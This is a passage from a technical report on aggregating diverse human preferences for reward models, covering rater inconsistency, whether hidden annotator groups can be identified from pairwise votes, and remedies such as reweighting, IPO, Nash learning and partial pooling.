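Most of the improvement does not affect pairwise votes, however, because it comes from adjusting the offsets, which cancel when one person compares two responses. That adjustment alone reduced the error by 7.5%. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs did fall by 5.7%, because of a minority of raters. *PEBS* links this to unusual offsets, but since offsets cancel, the slopes must be responsible.

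The method fits each person's ratings as a line through the same shared reward, even for two people with opposite tastes. A personal slope can therefore capture how strongly someone's ratings follow that reward, but not a different set of values. All but one of the fitted slopes were positive, so the method almost never reversed the shared ordering of two responses, and it still predicted 68.3% of choices correctly.

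This also limits the conclusions about demographics that *PEBS* can support. It tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation. Demographics therefore explain almost nothing about how people use the rating scale, but they might explain more about which answers people like.

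*Beyond Demographics* (2025) comes closer to that question, though it concerns subjective ratings of texts. Language models usually predicted a person's ratings better when given an identifier for that person, linked to examples of their earlier ratings, than when given their demographic profile. The paper also cites a 2023 study that found the reverse. On balance, the evidence suggests that most stable variation is between individuals within demographic groups. But none of these studies separates the variation in pairwise preferences into group differences, individual differences and noise, so their shares are unknown.

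### Disagreement or noise

Pooling treats annotators who choose at random the same way as annotators who judge the two answers equally good. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A by 3 and the rest choose at random. A wins 86% of the votes, and the pooled gap is 1.8. The votes would be the same if the other 20% had carefully compared the answers and found them equally good. A developer might want to discount the random votes but respect the considered ones.

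Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded preferences were never real preferences. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is typical of annotators, because the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. But only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent, so either the more consistent annotators must have supplied most of the pairs, or the median must exclude some of those annotators. They also classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as cases where the content gave no reasonable basis for a preference, so people who rate simple exchanges such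 as greetings inconsistently may still have firm views on subjects such as abortion.

PluriHarms compared ratings of equivalent requests that were worded differently. About 71% of these ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues say carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since they also appear among people who pass attention checks.

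Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half of an equally divided panel would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13-point gap as the shift caused by filtering.

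Raters who answered at random would pull a majority towards an even split but would not reverse it, except by chance in a small panel. Flips on this scale suggest that the removed raters were both more permissive and less consistent. Filtering therefore changes the values in the data as well as the amount of noise. The association may also be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

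The 18.6% applies to harm ratings of prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often filtering would reverse a choice between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people. *DICES Dataset* also calls for more work on telling sincere disagreement from rater error.

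Some apparent disagreement comes from forcing people to choose between acceptable responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt. One prompt asked about the country's independence, which can mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so a reward that keeps a single winner discards other acceptable responses.

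The 79% is weaker evidence of structured disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each acceptance were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-approved responses. The finding mainly shows that people will accept most reasonable answers, so many forced choices may record only slight preferences. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their sample is too small to compare ethnic groups.

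### How much shrinkage the data imply

The measured differences between demographic groups are too small to shrink a pooled gap much, according to original calculations for this report. The median difference between religious groups in Li and colleagues' study is about 10 points, as it would be if two equal groups agreed with a reward model 60% and 70% of the time. Treated as win probabilities, those rates give gaps of 0.41 and 0.85, which average 0.63. The pooled rate of 65% gives a gap of 0.62, about 1% less. Even a difference of 16 points would shrink the gap by only about 3%.

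This method can miss disagreements between groups, because a group that prefers longer answers and one that prefers shorter answers could agree with a reward model equally often. HUMAINE's statistical model allows for such differences by giving each chatbot an overall strength and separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. A parameter τ sets the typical size of the adjustments. Ignoring ties, the log-odds of preferring one chatbot to another vary across demographic profiles with a standard deviation of about 2.8τ.

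Petrova and colleagues present the disagreement as ranks and tie rates, which are easier to interpret than τ. Their prior favors small values of τ, with a mean of 1/12 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.25. By the attenuation formula, pooling would shrink gaps by about 1% at τ = 1/12 and 8% at τ = 0.25. These percentages reflect the prior, which so many votes could easily override, and they leave out individual differences within each demographic profile.

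Those individual differences could be much larger. If 68.3% of annotators prefer A in a pair (the same as the share of choices that *PEBS* predicted correctly), the pooled gap is 0.77. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap is about 0.80, so pooling hardly matters. If the standard deviation is 2, the average gap is about 1.2, and if it is 3, about 1.6. Data with one vote per person are consistent with all three standard deviations.

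Existing datasets probably also understate how much people disagree, because the responses in them are often too alike to reveal differences in annotators' values. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, by sampling repeatedly from one model. Only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed economic and physical security. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

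Nobody appears to have directly measured the gap between pooled and subgroup reward strengths in real preference data. Such a study would fit one reward to everyone and one to each group, on the same pairs, and compare the reward gaps in log-odds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works published up to October 2026. It gives a hypothetical example of a model that matches a whole population while getting every subgroup wrong, and describes this as a mathematical possibility, not an empirical result. Community Alignment's shared prompts and HUMAINE's demographic records would allow a first attempt at the measurement. In HUMAINE, the analyst would have to make sure that the groups had compared the same models equally often, because an algorithm chose each group's pairings separately, based on that group's earlier votes.

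## Can hidden groups be recovered from pooled comparisons?

If annotators form groups with different rewards, a developer cannot always find the groups from the choices alone, without knowing who made each one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Anonymous choices between two responses identify the share of annotators who prefer each response, but very different populations can produce the same shares, sometimes for every pair. The worked examples below are again original calculations.

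### An even split

Suppose annotators split evenly between responses A and B, and each answers once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that fit this result. Everyone might waver between the two. Half might always pick A while the other half always pick B. Or nobody might have a preference, but annotators have to answer, so they choose at random.

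| Population | Votes for A | Same person changes their answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data contain only the votes for A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for any two such populations, any test that uses only these votes will be wrong at least half the time on one of them.

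Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. If A gets 70% of the votes, 70% of annotators may prefer it and 30% may prefer B, or 40% may prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and pick each response equally often. If people without a preference tend to pick, say, the longer response, the votes don't even give the right balance between those who prefer A and those who prefer B.

Comparing more pairs of responses doesn't always reveal hidden groups. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail, 40% dislike it equally strongly, and they care about nothing else. If those who like detail pick the more detailed of two responses with probability p, that response gets 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p of all votes. In another population, 20% like detail just as much and 80% don't care, so they pick at random. The more detailed response then gets 0.2p + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2p of the votes. The two populations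 produce the same vote shares on every pair, even though 40% of the first population dislikes detail and nobody in the second does.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gave all five attributes weights near zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled win probabilities and 0.06 to 0.07 for those within each group. The square roots of these errors show that its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for each group. As the simulated groups were made more different, the ratio of the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

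These simulations show that a low pooled error can hide large errors within groups. They don't show that the groups can't be recovered, because a model with only one set of weights couldn't represent two opposed groups even if every vote carried a group label. The position paper also argues that no amount of pooled pairwise data can identify conflicting groups, but this is true of only some populations.

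### What choices between two responses identify

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) analyses a case close to real preference data, in which unlimited annotators each make one choice. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between people. If half the population has weights w and the other half has −w, the votes on every pair split evenly because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. This is true for any w, so the votes don't identify w.

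By the same identity, two people with exactly opposite weights cancel out in pairwise votes, so replacing them with another pair of opposites, or with two people who don't care, doesn't change the pooled result. But if the features vary enough, the votes do determine how many more people hold each set of weights than hold its exact opposite. In the example about detail, the votes show that people who like detail outnumber those who dislike it by 20 percentage points, but not whether the figures are 60% and 40%, or 20% and zero with the other 80% not caring.

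A developer who knows that there are exactly two groups can usually recover each group's reward gaps and share from the pooled win probabilities, provided there are at least five responses. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is then generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. With four responses, there are only six win probabilities for seven unknowns, which are three reward gaps per group and one group share. Five responses give ten win probabilities for nine unknowns.

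Both populations in the example about detail consist of two groups, so they are among the exceptions. Nearly opposite groups aren't exceptions, but recovering them would presumably take an enormous amount of data. Developers also rarely know how many groups there are.

Anonymous votes don't reveal the average reward either, even though knowing it doesn't require finding the groups. In another proof by Shirali and colleagues, two equal groups prefer one response to another with probabilities 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ, so that response gets two thirds of the votes whatever the value of τ. But the average reward gap between the responses is 0.69 when τ = 0 and 1.41 when τ = 0.3, and it grows without limit as τ approaches 1/3.

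Shirali and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to rank responses by average reward better than guessing. Their theorem covers every model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards, provided the number of votes doesn't depend on how rewards are distributed across people, though it may depend on the average rewards. They credit earlier versions to Siththaranjan and colleagues, for two responses and annotators who always pick their favourite, and to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, for the Bradley–Terry model.

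The theorem does not rule out methods that assume more about rewards. If each reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons between nearly identical responses contain information about the average weights, because the sigmoid is almost straight near an even split. In an earlier example, weights on caution averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and a one-unit difference in caution gave a pooled gap of 0.46, well below the average gap of 1. A difference of 0.1 units gives a pooled gap of 0.098, almost exactly the average gap of 0.1.

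But estimating such a small gap with a standard error of 10% takes about 40,000 votes, and annotators may not notice the difference. If the average depends on a few people with huge weights, the differences would have to be even smaller.

### Choices among three responses

Suppose half of annotators give a short, a medium and a long answer rewards of −3, 0 and 3, and the other half give them 3, 0 and −3. Annotators split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But if each annotator picks the best of all three, only 5% pick the medium answer, compared with a third if nobody cares about length. A pick from three shows that one person preferred that answer to both alternatives, whereas anonymous pairs don't show which comparisons came from the same person.

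Chidambaram and colleagues say that having each person choose once among three responses is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. They restate a theorem from economics, which Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012 in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, and apply it to language models. Raheja and Pochhi credit the impossibility result for pairs, and the need for three responses, to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram and colleagues.

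The theorem has several conditions besides unlimited data:

- Each person follows a logit model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.
- The features vary freely over some region that includes zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

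Datasets in which users write their own prompts are likely to break the last condition. The first condition is also a strong assumption, because developers don't know in advance which features of a text matter to people.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, in which utilities follow a normal distribution and can be correlated, so that someone who likes one long essay probably likes another. For n responses, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs. They prove that with at least three responses, infinitely many sets of parameters fit any pairwise win probabilities, and that choices among three responses narrow these to one set. The model doesn't need known features, but a normal distribution poorly describes two sharply opposed groups.

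Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The training method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which type each user belongs to and training a separate model for each type. The table shows accuracy in predicting each type's choices.

| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
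|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Offering a choice among three phrases instead of two raised accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below what was possible when the types were known. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra information in a three-way choice.

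Even a perfect estimate from such choices would not show that preferences differ between people. If every annotator wanted a long answer on half the days and a short one on the other half, the medium answer would still get 5% of the votes.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated labels from the same annotators can distinguish lasting differences between people from inconsistency within each person. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different annotators disagree about a pair with how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. The first rate exceeds the second by exactly twice the variance, across people, in the probability of preferring a given item in the pair.

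In all three populations from the start of the report, 73% of votes went to A and two different annotators disagree 39% of the time. The populations differ in how often a person asked twice gives different answers. This happens 39% of the time if everyone picks A with probability 0.73, never if 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, and 29% of the time if half pick A 96% of the time and the other half are indifferent.

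Shirali and colleagues use the same kind of data to estimate how much reward gaps vary. They prove that estimators that minimise an average loss, as most in machine learning do, can't recover this variance from anonymous votes. With two labels from the same person, a developer can estimate it by calculating the variance of the win probabilities and dividing by the square of the sigmoid's slope at the average gap.

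For the population with win probabilities of 96% and 50%, this gives the correct standard deviation of 1.6. But the calculation uses the average gap, also 1.6, which the developer doesn't know. Using the pooled gap of 1 instead would give a standard deviation of 1.2.

Both methods assume that a person's first and second answers are related only through their underlying preference. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random choices look like firm preferences. Spacing out the repeats or hiding them among other questions should reduce this problem.

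Saravanan and colleagues also simulated a developer who must decide, for each question, whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. With 512 ordinary votes per question, the decisions were little better than chance. Adding up to 64 repeated labels and 64 answers that allowed "no preference" made them reliable. Repeats alone didn't distinguish people with no preference from people who wavered, and the extra answer option alone didn't distinguish wavering from lasting disagreement. The simulated annotators had no memory of their earlier answers, and few real datasets have close to 512 votes per question. In practice, a developer would have to combine repeats from many similar questions.

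Lasting disagreement can also arise without groups, if a thousand people have a thousand different tastes. To find out which people share tastes, a developer needs each person's choices on many different pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights a person gives to features are identifiable if the pairs vary in as many independent ways as there are features. Their formula uses the probability that the person prefers one response to the other in each pair, which a single vote doesn't provide. Realistic reward models also have a very large number of features, so each person would have to compare very many pairs.

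### Signs of disagreement in pooled data

Anonymous votes can still show that a single reward leaves something out. In the essay example, the direct gap between A and B was 1, but the gap through the essay was 0.20.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops formal tests for such inconsistencies. Singh and Davidov fit one score per item, square the difference between each pair's observed and fitted results, and add up the squares, weighting each by the pair's number of comparisons. A large total means a single score per item doesn't explain the results. They designed the tests for numerical outcomes, such as the margin of victory in a game, and discuss an extension to the Bradley–Terry model.

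They also prove that the tests can't detect anything when the comparisons form no loops, as in the earlier chain from A to D to E to B. Tests can also miss inconsistencies that affect only a small part of a large design with few comparisons per pair.

Smaller inconsistencies take more votes to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the inconsistency in the essay example at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 160 votes on each of the three pairs. In Shirali and colleagues' counterexample, where the log-odds around the loop add up to only 0.03, the developer would need nearly 300,000 votes per pair for the same test. Real preference datasets contain few such loops, so a developer would usually have to test for inconsistencies between features or types of response instead.

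Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible utilities for each response rather than the single number an ordinary reward model gives. The method also produces r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses explain. A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from hidden context, such as who is choosing.

The essay example shows how pooled votes can contain this information. Consider a model in which each response's utility follows its own normal distribution, independent of the others, and A and B have the same standard deviation. This model fits the three pooled win probabilities exactly if the essay's standard deviation is 6.8 times that of A and B. It correctly identifies the essay as the contested response and preserves A's full lead over B.

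But the estimated spread depends on the model's assumptions. In the population that produced these votes, the essay's standard deviation is only about 2.5 times that of A or B, even counting the randomness in each choice. The model overstates the ratio because it assumes a normal distribution when the annotators are split into fans and critics. The method also fails when two equal groups have exactly opposite preferences, because every pair then splits evenly and equal average utilities fit the votes whatever the spread. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof, because distributional preference learning relies on assumptions about the shape of the variation that the votes alone can't confirm.

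Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels of HH-RLHF, without giving the models any information about which objective applied to each label. The method detected the hidden context and gave more uncertain utilities when the two objectives conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain utilities sharply reduced how often the reward model scored harmful answers to jailbreak prompts above safe ones. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong conflict in real text. But the conflict came from different labelling instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find groups of people with different values.

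### Other causes of a poor fit

A single reward can fit badly even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1 and B to C by 1, but the random variation in each gap is normal, with a standard deviation of 1, instead of logistic. Then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, so the log-odds for A over C exceed the sum of the other two by 0.42. That is about half the inconsistency in the essay example, and far more than in Shirali and colleagues' mixture of two groups.

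Cycles can arise without disagreement between annotators. Singh and Davidov found persistent cycles in National Basketball Association results, which involve no annotators. One team's style of play may work well against a particular opponent. Similarly, one person might judge two responses on accuracy when one contains an obvious error, and on style when neither does. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include irrational choices, multiple objectives and unrecorded circumstances, such as the day of the week, as well as differences between people.

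A good fit doesn't rule out hidden groups. Pooled labels from two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with a reward of zero for every response. To find out whether differences between people cause a poor fit, a developer would need enough labels from each annotator to fit rewards individually. If the model fits each person well, their different preferences are the likely cause. If the fit is still poor, something else must be contributing, such as the noise model or the way people make each comparison.

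## What can be done when one model must serve several groups?

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons can run into three problems. Different people may have judged different responses (confounding). Averaging their choices may have distorted the gaps between rewards (non-collapsibility). And each group's influence depends on how many labels it supplied, so a group may have more or less influence than it should. Most remedies address only one or two of these problems.

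| Remedy | Confounding | Non-collapsibility | Whose preferences count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign annotators to comparisons at random | Removes it | Stays | Depends on recruitment |
| Reweight groups to match a target population | Removes it for recorded groups | Stays | The developer must choose a target |
| Train on win rates instead of log-odds | Stays | Removes it | Depends on recruitment |
| Fit a separate reward for each group | Removes it for recorded groups | Removes it if group members agree | Still open |
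| State a rule for combining groups | Stays | Stays | Settles it |

### Collecting the comparisons

In the confounded version of the essay example, B came out ahead by 3.2, although everyone prefers A by 1. Assigning annotators to comparisons at random would have put A ahead by 0.20, and comparing all three pairs equally often would have raised its lead to 0.71.

Drawing both responses in each comparison independently from one source also prevents reversals like the one in the chain from A to D to E to B, if the reward model is flexible enough. Comparing every pair is rarely practical, since ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs.

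Random assignment has its own drawbacks. It sends obscure medical questions to laypeople, who may not be able to judge the answers. It also produces few labels from small groups. Among 1,000 random labels, a group that makes up 2% of annotators supplies about 20, so the standard error of the group's estimated win probability can be as large as 11 percentage points.

The usual approach is to collect extra labels from small groups and give each of those labels less weight in the analysis. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the collection as a budgeting problem, in which a developer with stated priorities decides which kinds of people to ask next and which comparisons to show them. How much each group should count in training is a separate decision. A developer could spend half the budget on a group that makes up 2% of the population, to learn its preferences accurately, and still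 give those preferences a weight of 2% in training.

All of this requires a record of who made each choice. A pseudonymous identifier is enough to link one person's labels. It takes almost no space to store, but the developer can't reconstruct it later if it wasn't saved.

### Weighting the groups

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in another, and the first group supplied 80% of the labels. The pooled win probability is 0.78. If the model will serve the two groups equally, the developer can standardise by averaging the two win probabilities with equal weights, which gives 0.60. The last column of the table shows the factor by which training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the model producing A rather than B.

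| Calculation | Win probability | Reward gap | Effect on the model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, 80/20 | 0.78 | 1.27 | × 310,000 |
| Standardised to 50/50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | × 58 |
| Equal-weight mean of the two gaps | – | 0.68 | × 850 |

The first row describes the people who happened to supply the labels. The second predicts how the intended users would vote. The third gives those users' average strength of preference, if log-odds measure strength in the same units for both groups. Averaging the log-odds therefore estimates a different quantity and is not a more accurate way to standardise.

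The developer can multiply each record's loss by the group's target share divided by that group's share of the labels for that kind of comparison. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The resulting estimate is less precise than one from equal-sized groups. With 1,000 labels, the standardised win probability has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if each group had supplied 500.

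These weights would change the result on the confounded essay data from a lead of 3.2 for B to a lead of 0.20 for A, the same lead that random assignment would give. To recover the full gap of 1, the developer has to fit a reward within each group first. The two groups' rewards and their average then all predict that 73% of people prefer A to B.

But a developer who predicts every pair this way, averages the predictions and fits one Bradley–Terry reward to them will get 0.71 again, because the averages are still inconsistent with any single reward. Averaging the groups' rewards instead avoids this inconsistency but requires assuming that the rewards' units are comparable.

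Weighting can't make up for judgments that nobody made, such as laypeople's choices on medical questions they never saw. It also balances only the groups that were recorded, so equal numbers of men and women on every pair would not guarantee equal numbers of fans and critics.

### Win rates instead of log-odds

Log-odds cause non-collapsibility because they don't average the way probabilities do, so a developer can try training on the probabilities themselves. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a family of objectives:

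average of Ψ( P̄(y beats z) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy supplies the response y, a fixed source supplies the alternative z, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds and a Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the policy maximises its win rate against the alternatives, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

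Let S(A) be A's Borda score, its win rate against alternatives from the fixed source. Relative to the reference policy, IPO's best policy shifts the log-ratio of A to B by

h = [ S(A) − S(B) ] / β

Each win probability is an average over annotators. If group g has share w_g of the annotators on every pair, and S_g(A) is A's win rate in that group, then S(A) is the sum of w_g · S_g(A). Substituting gives

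h = Σ_g w_g · [ S_g(A) − S_g(B) ] / β = Σ_g w_g · h_g

where h_g is the shift that IPO would produce from group g's labels alone. The pooled shift is exactly the weighted mean of the groups' shifts, so it is collapsible. This is the straight-line case from the medical examples, with win rates in place of risks.

For the groups with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, suppose the source supplies only A and B, equally often. With β = 0.1, training on each group alone would produce shifts of 4 and −2. Pooling the groups 80/20 gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, and pooling them equally gives 1. Under DPO, the separate shifts would be 22.0 and −8.5. Their 80/20 mean is 15.9, but training on the pooled labels gives 12.7.

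The loss that developers minimise is simple. For each record, it is

[ log π(w)/π_ref(w) − log π(l)/π_ref(l) − 1/(2β) ]²

with w the chosen response and l the rejected one. With β = 0.1, each vote pulls the log-ratio towards a shift of 5 in favour of its winner, and the policy settles at the average.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to solve a different problem. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, DPO's best policy never produces B, however large the penalty for moving away from the reference. A can easily win every comparison when the pair has only a few labels, even if 20% of people prefer B. IPO limits the shift from the reference to at most 1/β. They demonstrated the difference on small artificial problems without groups of annotators.

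The derivation holds only if every response is compared with the same alternatives by the same mix of annotators. On the confounded essay data, with equal numbers of comparisons, IPO would still shift the policy towards B. Even without confounding, the shift depends on the alternatives. The table uses β = 0.1 and the original essay example.

| Sampled alternatives | Shift from fans alone | Shift from critics alone | Pooled shift |
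|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| A, B and the essay equally | 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Almost only the essay | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The pooled shift is the mean of the groups' shifts in every row, but it falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last. Fans and critics agree completely about A and B, yet IPO assigns the two groups different shifts once the essay is among the alternatives. Win rates average correctly, but they measure the strength of a preference only relative to the other alternatives.

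IPO also has the Borda rule's other weaknesses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed way of sampling alternatives guarantees that IPO ranks a majority winner first. For some populations whose majority preferences contain no cycle, changing the sampling can move the majority winner to any position except last.

They also prove that every population has a sampling distribution that works, typically one that samples popular responses more often. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked three responses K, L, M and 40% ranked them L, M, K, and the Borda rule put L first although K wins both of its majority votes. IPO would put K first if M made up less than a fifth of the alternatives, but the developer must already know the preferences to choose that share. Sampling popular responses more often can also make the policy less varied.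 Chen and colleagues show that the policy can oscillate or collapse onto a few responses if each round of training generates the next round's data.

### Nash learning

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent the contradictions in pooled data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. In the essay example, a preference model could represent win rates of 73%, 55% and 50% without having to fit them to one score per response. A's win rate against B would stay the same whatever happened to the essay.

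The method then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. During training, the current policy and an opponent each generate a response, and the preference model scores the pair. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original one. This takes more computation than DPO, which needs neither a separate preference model nor new responses during training.

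Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people and three responses, where majority preferences form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common, Nash learning produces each response about a third of the time. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward would select a single response, and a tiny change in the population could change which one. Their text summarisation experiments used a language model as the judge and didn't test whether different groups fared better.

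Without a cycle, the outcome is less even-handed. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one response beats all others by majority vote, the Nash solution is that response alone. If people split 51 to 49 between two responses, the policy never produces the one the 49% prefer unless a penalty keeps it near its reference policy. Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee on average reward, but that guarantee doesn't cover each group separately.

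Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each response a probability that reflects the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise votes don't generally reveal these shares, but they set upper limits on them. If people always vote according to their rankings, everyone who ranks K first votes for it in every comparison, so that group can't be larger than K's lowest vote share. In the example above, the limits are 60% for K, 40% for L and zero for M. They add up to 100%, so the votes determine the shares exactly. In other cases, a range of shares fits the votes, and Kim and colleagues choose a policy that suits the whole range. The limits can fail if people sometimes vote against the response they rank first.

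Confounding affects preference models too. Suppose the essay data contain direct comparisons of A with B, but fans and critics still judge different pairs. In the records, A then beats B, B beats the essay, and the essay beats A. The Nash solution without a penalty would produce B a third of the time, although everyone prefers A to B.

### Unknown and varying preference strength

Another approach keeps a single reward but doesn't assume that a sigmoid links the reward gap between two responses to people's choices. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any increasing curve. One of its methods fits the curve and the policy together, another estimates the curve by regression at each step, and a third uses only the ranking of the reward gaps.

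Replacing the logistic curve with a flatter one helps when annotators share a reward function but differ in how decisively they choose. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and each annotator's two preferences are equally strong. In log-odds, each of these gaps is 0.5 for half the annotators and 4 for the other half, and the gap from A to C is twice as large. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, and A beats C 87% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict 94% for the third. A flatter curve fits all three and correctly makes the gap from A to C twice as large as the others.

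Kallus's method doesn't help with fans and critics. B and the essay tie in the pooled data, so any strictly rising curve gives them equal rewards. A would then have to beat both equally often, which it doesn't. Kallus assumes that individual differences are noise around a common reward, independent of the prompt and responses. His experiments with artificial data and the language model Qwen3 test robustness to assuming the wrong curve, not to groups with opposed preferences.

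MixDPO also learns how much people's decisiveness varies, but it assumes a particular shape for the variation. Its loss replaces DPO's sigmoid with an average over possible strengths b:

−log( average over b of σ(b · Δ) )

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one. A fixed b would give ordinary DPO. Imai and colleagues let b follow either a lognormal or a gamma distribution. They approximate the lognormal with 16 random draws per update and compute the gamma with a series of 1,000 terms. Both distributions allow only positive values, so MixDPO can represent people who care more or less about a difference but not people with the opposite preference.

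MixDPO needs no group labels. Imai and colleagues report that it improved the overall performance of a model with 2.8 billion parameters by 11.2 points. On PRISM, it increased the average margin across demographic groups, where the margin is the difference in log-probability between the response people preferred and the one they rejected. These larger margins are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method can also enlarge them by moving the policy further in the same direction.

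### Keeping people apart

The most direct way to avoid pooling is to fit a reward for each person, but most people supply too few labels. Partial pooling is a compromise between a personal estimate and the population average. *PEBS* gives the personal estimate a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's own estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the personal estimate and the average. As someone supplies more ratings, V falls and the personal estimate gets more weight.

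The calculation takes little compute and leaves the reward model unchanged. On PRISM, it beat the population average once a person had supplied about five ratings, while estimates based only on that person's ratings needed about 20. But it made predictions worse for 28% of raters. *PEBS* also warns that estimates for people with few ratings are pulled hardest towards the average, which could hurt groups that are underrepresented in the data.

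In a further experiment, relabelling PRISM's pairs with the adjusted rewards and retraining raised accuracy on new users by 8.8 points for one language model and 12.9 for another. But the adjustments almost never change which of two responses gets the higher reward. If the new labels recorded only which response won, the unadjusted reward model would have produced nearly the same labels, so most of the gain probably came from the relabelling rather than the adjustments.

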